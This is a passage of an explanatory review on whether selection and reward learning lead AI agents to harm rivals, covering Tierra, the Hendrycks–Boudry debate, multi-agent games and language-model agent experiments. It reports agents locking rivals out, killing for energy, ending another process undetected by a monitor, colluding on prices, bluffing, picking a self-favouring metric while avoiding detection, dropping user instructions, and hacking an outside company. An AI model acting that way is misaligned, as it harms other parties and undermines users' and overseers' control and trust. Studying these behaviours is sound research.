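Ray later found hyper-parasites, programs that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite used its processor time to copy the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, although they could not represent a rival or plan against one.

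In the terms used for the warehouse, the hyper-parasites practised seizure, because they took processor time and used it themselves. The original parasites were milder, since a host can still use its code after another program has run it. Tierra provides little evidence about deprivation, because its rules let programs read and run each other's code but not overwrite it, which ruled out the most direct way to destroy a rival. The memory also had room for up to 750 programs of the original length, and spite against one neighbour is unlikely to spread in a population that large.

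### From evolution to AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that similar pressures will act on advanced AI. He expects competition among companies and armed forces to produce agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) argues that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies.

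*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on the same argument, uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at humans' expense. One of its examples is a system that helps people develop AI that is more intelligent but harder for them to understand. Such a system could spread because customers liked it, without damaging any competitor. So even if Hendrycks is right about selfishness, sabotage between AI systems needs a further condition, such as selection on relative payoff in a small pool.

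If users are choosing among the models of five companies, all the agents that run one model succeed or fail together. There are then five competitors, even if there are millions of agents, so Schaffer's weight on each rival is one quarter rather than close to zero. This holds only if selection acts on whole models and a model's behaviour can affect how its rivals perform.

Hammond and colleagues think evolution may have favoured vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders in humans, and that competitive training could favour such traits in AI. They suggest this might happen if developers select systems by their performance relative to others, or give them opposed objectives, such as controlling the same limited resource. They distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist even when no agent can adapt. They also expect AI systems to change faster than animals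 do, because developers can update a model directly and rewrite or recombine its parts.

Their main example is an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which language-model agents could give resources to one another and successful strategies passed to later generations. Pilgrim and colleagues say the better-performing half of the agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Hammond and colleagues report that Claude agents cooperated around 80–90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents cooperated least. The same selection rule led to different results with different models. However, declining to give is milder than harming, and the experiment couldn't rule out that the models tended to rewrite strategies in a particular direction regardless of which ones succeeded.

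### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many docile animals because breeders stop aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that the result depends on who controls reproduction. Humans decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

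They add that AI development is only loosely Darwinian in other ways. Engineers borrow ideas from competing products and redesign whole systems, while natural selection mostly works through small changes within a line of descent. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI researcher Luc Steels finds the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" because AI systems could improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations.

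Boudry and Friederich accept that a "domesticated" system can be unsafe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power would be very dangerous.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make almost the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They are less confident that breeding will stay under control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their objection that breeders rarely select farm animals for traits that would make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that many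 people can copy and modify openly available models, and that some will select for attacks or for getting past filters.

Boudry answers that selection by many breeders with different aims is still breeding, and that chess programs have not become harder to control as they have surpassed human players. But the chess example is weak evidence about harm to rivals, because a chess program can act only on the board and has never had the chance to interfere with its opponent outside the game.

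Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that this is "not without risk", but notes that breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

This objection is stronger against spite than against an open bid for power. A dog breeder can usually tell which dog bites, but the warehouse owner sees 55 deliveries from A, 30 from B and 60 from C, and may conclude that B's program is bad. The owner completely controls which programs are copied and never wanted sabotage, but still selects for it. Domestication protects rivals only if the person choosing can see the harm and counts it against the system that caused it.

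Boudry and all three of his opponents want to keep self-replicating agents out of the wild, but they disagree about how near that danger is. Müller and colleagues cite reports from 2025 and 2026 of AI systems copying themselves without permission or explicit prompting. Boudry replies that a deployed language model's deceptions don't affect its future spread, so current models lack the feedback that gives genes something like interests. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and open evolution until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

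### Which training methods score agents against one another

Selection can favor harming rivals only if an agent's score depends on how its rivals do and the agent can affect how they do. Most common ways of building AI systems lack at least one of these conditions.

| Method | What determines the score | Can one candidate lower another's result? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word of a fixed text | The model's own errors | No |
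| Reinforcement learning on a task done alone | The agent's own result | No |
| Reinforcement learning that compares attempts in a group | The result minus the group's average | Only if the attempts share an environment |
| Evolving prompts or code on a fixed benchmark | Each candidate's own result, which developers then compare | Not if candidates run separately |
| Self-play, where an agent plays copies of itself | Winning or losing | Yes, within the rules of the game |
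| Population training in shared games | Results against other members | Yes |
| Choice by users after release | Performance compared with other products | Only if the systems can interfere with each other |

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites its own code, belongs in the fourth row. Boudry points out that its programs are selected to reproduce mainly for solving coding problems that humans have chosen. One program can outscore another but can't break it. Self-play is different because the opponent's loss is part of the objective. It was central to AlphaGo, the example Hammond and colleagues use, but a Go player can harm its opponent only by making better moves.

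Training that compares attempts within a group can also reward harm, though less obviously. In one widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, a model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Normally the attempts run separately, so none can affect another. Suppose instead that *N* attempts share a server, and one of them gives up *c* points to make another lose *h*. The group's average falls by (*c* + *h*)/*N*, so the attacker's score relative to the average rises if (*c* + *h*)/*N* > *c*. This simplifies to *h*/(*N* − 1) > *c*, the same condition as for spite. With eight attempts, an attacker that gives up one point has to take more than seven from a single victim, but if it slows down all the others, it needs to take only a little more than one from each. A developer who put the attempts on one server to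 save money could therefore start reinforcing sabotage without changing the task or the reward.

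## Do agents that learn from reward come to harm rivals?

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever brought reward, so it can favour an attack that nobody planned, much as selection can. Since 2017, several research teams have trained agents in simple games where they could harm one another. These experiments recorded what the agents did, whereas Harris used grid worlds to measure which positions would be useful to an agent. The best-known experiments are from 2017 to 2019, and some used neural networks with only two hidden layers of 32 units each.

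### Two agents and a few apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduces a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth one point, and another grows in its place after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits "tag" the other agent, which removes it from the game for a set time. Tagging earns no points and the victim loses none, so each agent's payoff is absolute (it depends only on the apples that agent collects). An agent's only reason to tag is to have the apples to itself for a while.

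Each agent learned from its own experience to estimate how much reward each action would eventually bring. It saw only the part of the grid around it and treated the other agent as part of its surroundings. Neither agent could send messages or reason about what the other was learning.

The experimenters measured aggressiveness as the number of times the agents fired divided by the time both were in play. They varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out, and took the measurement after 40 million steps of training. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or time-outs were long. These differences appeared early in training, and where further training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

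Leibo and colleagues call the length of the time-out the "conflict-cost", but the victim loses that time, while the tagger loses only the time it spends aiming. Suppose an apple appears every five steps and the agents normally share them equally. If tagging takes ten steps, the tagger misses one apple. With a time-out of 50 steps, it gets ten apples instead of five, a net gain of four. With a time-out of five steps, it gains half an apple, which is less than it gave up. If apples grew faster than one agent could pick them, the tagger would gain nothing from being alone. The experiment didn't test what would happen if attackers lost points for each shot.

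The experimenters then matched agents trained where apples were plentiful, which rarely fired, against agents trained where apples were scarce, which fired often. In most of the settings where individual and joint interests conflicted, the results formed a prisoner's dilemma. An aggressive agent did best against a peaceful one, because it could take all the apples. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none.

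### Larger networks and longer horizons

*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with larger networks tagged rivals more often at every level of scarcity. Larger networks had the opposite effect in the team's other game, so this result on its own doesn't show that capable agents harm their rivals by default.

In the game Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Some pairs learned to find each other and then hunt together. In other pairs, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before catching it. Wolves controlled by larger networks hunted alone less often than those controlled by smaller ones.

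Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. An agent in Gathering can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but hitting a moving rival takes skill. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easier than hunting together, which requires each wolf to respond to the other. In both games, a larger network helped agents learn the harder behaviour, which was hostile in Gathering and cooperative in Wolfpack.

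Agents that gave more weight to later rewards cooperated less in both games. In Gathering this is probably because tagging has a delayed benefit, which fits Harris's finding that trapping a rival became useful only with a longer planning horizon. But when apples were very plentiful, even far-sighted agents did not learn to tag. Agents that learned from a larger store of recent experience tagged less, because the extra experience improved their dodging more than their aim. Whether an agent learned to attack in Gathering therefore depended on its abilities as well as on whether the apple supply and the time-out made an attack worthwhile.

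### When driving others out saves the resource

The apples in Gathering always grow back. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), which shares some authors with the first study, regrowth depended on how many apples the agents left behind. At each step, an empty spot had a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four others were nearby, 5% if there were three or four, and 1% if there were one or two. If there were none, nothing grew there again until the game restarted after 1,000 steps. A tagged agent was removed from the game for 25 steps.

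A single agent learned to harvest without running out of apples, but groups went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 games, the agents wandered and picked whatever they found. Apples remained plentiful, and the agents soon stopped tagging because it didn't benefit them. Then they became efficient harvesters and stripped the map within about 500 steps. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

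After about 1,500 games, the agents began to tag one another, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful too. The total harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level, because tagged agents spent time in time-out and the apples could support the smaller number still harvesting. In a comparison run without the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the game ended. Agents that removed competitors preserved the apples for those that remained, though none was trying to conserve them.

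Individual incentives led agents to tag more than was best for the group. Late in training, the experimenters compared agents that tagged with agents that didn't, in groups with different numbers of each. An agent collected more apples by tagging, however many of the others tagged, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. But the group collected the most apples when seven of its members did not tag.

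In another experiment, only one agent out of twelve had a beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested its apples slowly enough for them to grow back. The other eleven generally exhausted the apples on the rest of the map, and the armed agent collected more than they did. Perolat and colleagues compare the armed agent to an owner, who has reason to preserve a resource because nobody else will get the future harvest.

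When all twelve agents could tag, inequality depended on the map. In regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one could take most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but the other agents never caught up if one region was richer. When the experimenters added entrances or removed the walls, being first brought no lasting advantage.

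The contest models suggested that attacking one rival is less worthwhile when there are many others, because they all share the benefit. Yet groups of twelve agents still fought over territory. A likely reason is that an agent that drives rivals from its own patch gets nearly all the apples they would have picked there, since most of the other agents are too far away to take any. The incentive to attack probably depends more on the number of rivals at the same patch than on the number in the game.

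### Locking away the ramps

The agents in these games removed their rivals only temporarily. In hide-and-seek, agents instead learned to take away a tool from their rivals. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

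After that, the hiders received +1 at each step if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The game was therefore zero-sum, apart from a penalty for leaving the play area. The experimenters gave no reward for touching boxes or ramps, but each team had to adapt as the other improved.

| Games played, approximately | New strategy |
|---|---|
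| From the start | Seekers learn to chase and hiders to run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers move ramps up to the shelters and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them before the seekers can move |
| 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
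| Later | Hiders lock every unused box before building their shelter |

These numbers vary between runs. In one timed run, the hiders took 132 million games, or 34 hours of computing, to learn to lock the ramps.

Locking the ramps is a clear case of deprivation, because the hiders had no use for the ramps themselves. In a simpler version of the game, where agents could not lock ramps, the hiders kept the ramp from the seekers by pulling it into their room and blocking the doors. Once the seekers had found a use for loose boxes, the hiders locked those too.

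The hiders benefited from moving the seekers' ramps because the reward was zero-sum. The seekers could succeed only when the hiders failed, so the ramps were a threat to the hiders. If the seekers had been rewarded for something unrelated, such as collecting apples elsewhere, the hiders would have had no reason to move the ramps. Hide-and-seek therefore shows that agents can learn to deprive rivals of tools when their goals are directly opposed, but not that agents with unrelated goals will do so.

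The hiders had a reason to disable the ramps as soon as the seekers could use them, but they also needed enough training and a varied enough environment to learn how. With much smaller batches of data for each training update, the agents failed to learn the game properly. Only two of the six stages appeared when the environment had no walls and everything always started in the same place.

### Agents that learned to leave each other alone

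Agents that have a weapon and face a shortage don't always attack each other. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) put agents in a room with a shrinking safe zone. Agents lost health outside the zone and could restore it by picking up healing items. They could also hit one another with a short-range weapon. Every agent received one point for each step it stayed alive. Fanti varied the other rewards and the rule for ending the game, and trained each version for ten million steps. The table shows the versions with two agents.

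| Other rewards | The game ends when | Kills |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both agents are dead | The most of any version, but fewer than one per game |
| −1 for each step while dead | One agent is left | Almost none |
| −1 for each step while dead, +100 for a kill and −100 for dying | One agent is left | Close to none, rising slowly |

In the middle version, killing the opponent ended the game, so the survivor stopped earning points. In one run, the agents swung their weapons constantly when alone but almost stopped when the opponent came within reach. This didn't require concern for the other agent, because each could earn more while the other stayed alive. Salib and Goldstein's argument about trade relies on the same kind of incentive. The bonus for a kill had little effect, probably because it was worth no more than surviving another hundred steps.

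In the version with no extra rewards, the agents did not seek each other out but usually attacked when they met. Killing a rival helped only slightly, by leaving more healing items and more room in the safe zone. Attacking also had almost no downside for the attacker, so training did little to discourage it. This is a problem for any experiment that uses the number of attacks to measure motive, because some attacks may be little more than noise.

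Fanti's results are weak evidence, since his agents had far less training than the hide-and-seek agents and sometimes failed even to stay in the safe zone. They were also less restrained in two-against-two games, where opponents attacked when they met and seem to have learned to keep their distance. Fanti thinks more training on the end of the game, when space runs out, might bring back the fighting.

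### Rewards for fairness and peace

Developers can also change how much an agent cares about what others get. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a reward based on a model of fairness from economics. For two agents, it is

own points − α × (how far the agent is behind) − β × (how far it is ahead)

so α acts like envy and β like guilt. In larger groups, the agent averages these differences over all the others. The full version also smooths each agent's points over time, so that apples collected at slightly different moments count as roughly simultaneous.

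This formula can be rewritten as the mixed payoff used earlier, own points minus *k* times the rival's. When the agent is behind, *k* equals α/(1 + α), and when it is ahead, *k* equals −β/(1 − β). The strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05, which give a *k* of about 0.83 for envy and −0.05 for guilt. An envious agent therefore has an almost purely relative payoff whenever a rival is richer.

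One experiment tests almost directly whether agents harming each other depends on their payoffs. Two agents collect apples in separate rooms, and one room has twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room can press a button that removes all the uncollected apples from the richer room, but it gains no apples by doing so. Agents rewarded only for their own apples did not press the button, while envious agents did. Both kinds of agent had the same button and the same shortage of apples, so the difference in reward explains the difference in behaviour.

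Guilt worked better in a game called Cleanup. Five agents shared an orchard that stopped producing apples unless an agent cleaned waste out of the water supply, which left that agent less time to pick apples. Ordinary agents failed to keep the orchard productive. In groups of five agents with guilt, two regularly cleaned and the group harvested far more. The agents did not need to punish one another, but nearly all of them needed to have guilt, because selfish agents could exploit those that had it.

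In a game much like the one with regrowing apples, an agent could fine another agent 50 points by giving up one of its own. Guilt helped only slightly in this game, and envy helped much more. One envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined those who picked too many. But the fines used up much of what the group gained. Hughes and colleagues therefore found one change of reward that led to cooperation without attacks, and another that protected the apples by giving agents a reason to attack.

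Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, try to produce peaceful behaviour more directly. They compare pairs of whole games by a measure such as the share of time agents spend untagged. They use these comparisons to train a model that assigns a reward to each action, and the agents learn from that reward instead of from the apples. They report that this brings behaviour closer to the chosen goal than ordinary rewards do, and that they can combine several goals. They tested the method in one environment and call it a proof of concept. It also requires someone to control every agent's rewards, which rival owners may not allow.

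Researchers still use these games. *SocialJax* (2025) collects test environments based on the Leibo and Hughes teams' conditions for a social dilemma, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) continues the work on fairness. Caftory and colleagues describe the three phases of the apple-harvesting game as typical. But using a game as a test does not replicate the original experiment. The main support for the link between scarcity and tagging is that it appeared in both Gathering and the regrowing orchard, which have different rules but come from overlapping teams. The effect of network size is less certain because it reversed between two games in the same study.

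### Did the designers build in the result?

A sceptic can point out that the designers of Gathering gave the agents a beam as a weapon, made apples scarce and then found that the agents fought. Firing the beam was one of only eight actions, and the agents had no way to help each other, so their use of the beam was not a spontaneous discovery of violence.

The objection explains less well when the agents attacked, which depended on what they gained by it. The beam was available in every version of Gathering, yet how often agents used it changed with the apple supply. In the orchard, agents stopped tagging at first and resumed hundreds of games later, when it had become useful. Fanti's agents also had a weapon, and some of them learned not to use it on each other.

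The orchard's designers chose the rule for regrowth, but the agents began with plenty of apples and created the shortage by harvesting too fast. A system that gets better at exploiting a shared resource can therefore create the conditions in which attacking others becomes worthwhile.

Agents also sometimes used objects in their environment against rivals. In a variation on hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pieces of food in an empty room. The seekers earned three points for each piece they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. Before the seekers could move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while a third waited behind them and then brought a box to close the trap, leaving its partners room to get out. The experimenters had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

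The experimenters hadn't intended the boxes to be used this way and were surprised. But they had made the game zero-sum and kept the seekers from moving for half of it. The hyper-parasites in Tierra are better evidence that harm can arise without a purpose-built weapon, because Ray didn't give those programs opposed goals. Together, the two cases show that removing every obvious weapon from an environment may not make it safe, especially for a rival that can't respond.

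A more serious limitation is that agents in Gathering couldn't plant more apples, trade them or agree to take turns, so the experiment didn't compare attacking with most of the peaceful alternatives that real rivals might have. Perolat and colleagues note a similar limitation in their own model, whose agents couldn't bargain, try to reach a consensus or appeal to local officials, as people who share a fishery or a pasture can. The agents' fights are therefore weak evidence against the argument that rivals who can make a deal would settle.

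## Do language-model agents harm rivals?

The agents in Gathering and hide-and-seek learned how to treat their rivals from a reward that an experimenter wrote. Language-model agents start an experiment with habits from their training, and they take their goals from instructions in ordinary language. They can also write to one another, so experiments can show whether rivals make deals as well as whether they attack.

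### Three agents and one program

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the most informative experiment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. In each episode, the company told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies had no information at first that the others existed. The company ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

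Every model in the test started a fight. The copies quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to cut off each other's access and work while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the fight ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to go on.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to end it, such as standing down.
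- Unsettled: the conflict was still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 settled within two hours. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were among the dozens that never settled.

The 98% figure measures how the conflicts ended, not how often the agents attacked. In some episodes with the two Mythos models, one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic says these models often locked the others out before finding a better solution, and it concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force more quickly. But the results don't show that more capable models are less restrained, since Mythos 5 was highly capable and very likely to make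 peace. Its early attacks did limited harm because an agent can restore access it has taken away. If an early attack had destroyed something irreplaceable, a later truce would have been worth much less.

The agents usually reached a truce after they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then repaired what they had damaged, left written apologies and asked a human to step in. Some Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent assigned the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen choosing a metric for its own advantage. The agents assigned Go and TypeScript lost and gave up the program.

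This tournament resembles Clifton's simulated war, in which rivals replace a destructive fight with a less destructive contest and the loser hands over the prize. A commitment problem could have prevented this arrangement, because the losing agents had little to gain by keeping their word. They kept it anyway and abandoned what their users had asked for. Owners who want agents to carry out instructions may object to agents giving up those instructions in a negotiation.

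The rivals were copies of one model, which may have helped. Anthropic found in other experiments that copies tend to act alike. For example, when 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 gave their first code branch the same name. An agent that intends to honour a tournament has some reason to expect the same of its copy. But similarity can also make things worse. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment. Each of these episodes used only one model, so they don't show whether Mythos 5 can make peace with a model like Opus 4.6 that keeps escalating.

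### What the agents were fighting over

Each of the three agents had its own virtual machine, but they fought because the program could run in only one of the three languages. Harris built the same kind of rivalry into his grids, where each agent's reward depended on a shared outcome. Giving each agent its own copy of the program would have ended the conflict, whereas more computing power would not have.

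Anthropic's attempt to have groups of agents build an online fantasy game supports this. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, made conflicting changes and abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted.

When agents faced a real shortage, submitting jobs to a system with limited bandwidth and no way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The agents harmed one another greatly, but none of them gained from it. This was closer to the case of the overused battery, which the claim about rivals leaves out, than to an attack.

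### Killing for energy, and spoiling a job

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested a case closer to the standard example of competition for resources. They put two agents side by side on a grid with no food. Each had 20 units of energy and used one unit per step if it stayed still or two if it moved. An agent could share its energy, send messages, or kill the other agent and take its energy. Killing at the start would have roughly doubled the attacker's remaining time. The instructions didn't set a goal but said that an agent dies when its energy runs out.

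GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of its trials. The experimenters then told the agents, in one added sentence, that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before.

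These percentages probably come from six trials per model, since they are all multiples of one sixth and the averages and standard deviations for sharing also fit six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. Even if the sentence had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The trials show that some models will kill for energy, but only roughly how often. They also used models from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

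The agents in *The Energy Society*, five small language models that shut down if their energy ran out, rarely used their option to spoil a job for everyone. All the sabotage came from the agent running Qwen3-8B, when it was instructed to maximise its own energy. The table shows that the two tests have little in common.

| | Masumori and Ikegami | *The Energy Society* |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | Kill a neighbour | Make one job worthless |
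| Direct gain for the attacker | The victim's energy | None |
| Other ways to get energy | None nearby, unless the other agent shares | Other jobs, worth 200, 500 or 800 units |
| Stated goal | None | Maximise your own energy, in the setting where sabotage occurred |
| Result | Three of eight models attacked, in 50% to 83.3% of trials | One of five models used sabotage, four times in all |

Killing a neighbour was a way to seize resources, whereas sabotaging a job only deprived rivals of it, which brings little to an agent with an absolute payoff. Agents in the Energy Society could choose only one action a day, so a saboteur also gave up the chance to earn energy from a job. There were normally twelve jobs a day for five agents, so losing one did rivals little harm.

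The Energy Society gave its agents a reason to want rivals to fail, because agents that solved the same job split the reward. But sabotage destroyed the reward they were competing for. A better test would let an agent spend resources to make one rival fail at a job while leaving the reward available to the other agents.

The agents could also mislead one another when they recommended jobs before each day's work. Agents told to maximise their own energy were more likely to recommend the same job to several others while leaving themselves out, which would have made the others split a reward. This may have been bad advice rather than a trick, but it took fewer resources than sabotage and could have benefited the adviser.

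The instructions had a much clearer effect on how much the same models helped one another. No agent in the standard version gave away any energy when told to maximise its own. When told to maximise the group's energy, the agent running Gemma4-E4B spent 29% of its actions on donations, mostly to revive agents that had shut down, and it sometimes shut down too.

### Selfish agents attack their own kind

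In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave different values to agents in a simulated society of prehistoric hunter-gatherers. Each run started with eight agents, two of each type. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their relatives, reciprocal agents about those who cared for others in return, and universal agents about everyone. An agent could rob another to gain the other's health points, or fight it and gain none, so the simulation distinguished taking a rival's resources from only depriving the rival of them.

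Killing was rare and occurred when resources were scarce. Selfish agents attacked other selfish agents, whom they saw as a deadly threat because they expected no help or sharing from them. Kin-focused agents attacked selfish ones pre-emptively. Attackers chose their victims partly by how they expected them to behave, whereas in the contest models the choice depended on who was likely to win.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the agents were following the values assigned to them, so the attacks don't show that a language model is selfish by default. But the experimenters did not decide in advance which types would survive. Children inherited their parents' type, and each type could die out. By step 80, selfish agents remained in four of the twenty runs and universal agents in twelve.

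This result limits the argument that selection in small groups rewards harm. Schaffer's calculation compares an attacker's payoff with the average of its rivals but leaves out how the rivals respond. In this simulation, agents remembered each other's actions and could refuse to work together. When the experimenters hid the agents' types, the selfish agents soon revealed theirs by acting aggressively, and they died out in all four runs. Selection is more likely to reward sabotage when nobody can identify the saboteur, as with the warehouse owner who saw only the number of deliveries.

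Learning more about rivals doesn't always make agents more peaceful, though. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents compete with military units and factories and share a natural environment. If an attacker with five military units fights a rival with three, both lose three, and the attacker can use its remaining two to take up to two of the rival's factories. When agents could see what their neighbours had, they attacked more often, but more of them survived together and they preserved more of the environment. Similarly, the harvest in the regrowing orchard recovered after agents began to tag one another.

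Agents in this game could also announce their next attack. The announcements made extinction less likely but did not reduce the fighting. Some agents lied in their announcements even when the instructions did not allow it. They lied more when they had permission, mostly by bluffing or diverting attention from the real target, and less often by attacking someone they had promised to spare. An announcement that requires no sacrifice to make is therefore a weak basis for a truce, as the bargaining models would predict.

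### Ending a competitor's process

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic shortage. An agent has to train a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, on a computer that it shares with another running program. There isn't enough free memory to load the data. The agent can redesign its own work to use less memory, or end the other program to free memory. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro had about 200 megabytes free and a 320-megabyte file to load, and it ended the other program.

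This was one of five competition scenarios, each with 20 cases. Huang and colleagues counted a case only if the agent carried out the harmful act and a second model monitoring it did not detect it. Across the five scenarios, the rate for Qwen3.5-27B was 48%, falling to 37% when the experimenters warned the monitor about the kinds of deception this model was good at. The agent may have attempted just as many attacks after the warning, with the monitor catching more of them.

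The count leaves out attacks that the monitor noticed, so the rate of attempted attacks may be higher than 48%. But the instructions made attacks more likely. In the memory scenario, they described direct shutdowns as a common way to compete for limited resources, and they told the agent to justify every action it took. The experiment is better evidence that models will act on a suggestion to disable a competitor than that they would think of it themselves.

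### Cooperation at someone else's expense

When agents can set prices or quantities but have no way to disable each other, they often cooperate. Anthropic gave between three and eight agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Even without direct communication, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

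*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied agents that ran on Gemini Pro and chose quantities instead of prices. In one game, each unit earned 15 minus the total quantity both agents chose. If each agent chose 5, each would earn 25, and neither could earn more by changing only its own quantity. If both cut back to 3.75, each would earn about 28.1. But if one then raised its quantity to 5.625, it would earn about 31.6 and the other would earn about 21.1.

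Both agents started with a quantity of 5. One cut its quantity to 4, the other followed two rounds later, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75. In the sixth round, the experimenters made one agent choose 5.625. The other retaliated by raising its quantity to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the experimenters had the offender make a large concession. Cooperation weakened as the last round approached, and in the final round the agents played for their own immediate profit.

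The agents also cooperated only under certain conditions. They acted selfishly when their instructions covered only a single round, or when one of them had much more at stake than the other. With more than two agents, cooperation broke down if each could see only the group's total. In a related game about sharing a network, the instructions explained why lower bids would benefit everyone and advised the agent to punish anyone who took advantage. Yao and colleagues therefore found that the agents could sustain cooperation but did not always think of it unaided.

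Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses, set up a competition between vending machines in which the model-run firms broke their price agreements. Breaking a price agreement takes some sales from a rival, but it doesn't damage the rival's machine or stop the rival from responding. Customers may even gain from the lower prices, which they would normally expect from competition.

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their target was an outsider, so the incident is not an example of rivals harming one another.

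### Why do they attack?

One explanation is that the agents reason about means and ends as the default view predicts. In Anthropic's codebase experiment, the instructions didn't mention other agents, yet the agents saw that they could not finish the job unless they stopped the others. A Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable. The agent took both scruples and instrumental reasons into account, much as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem.

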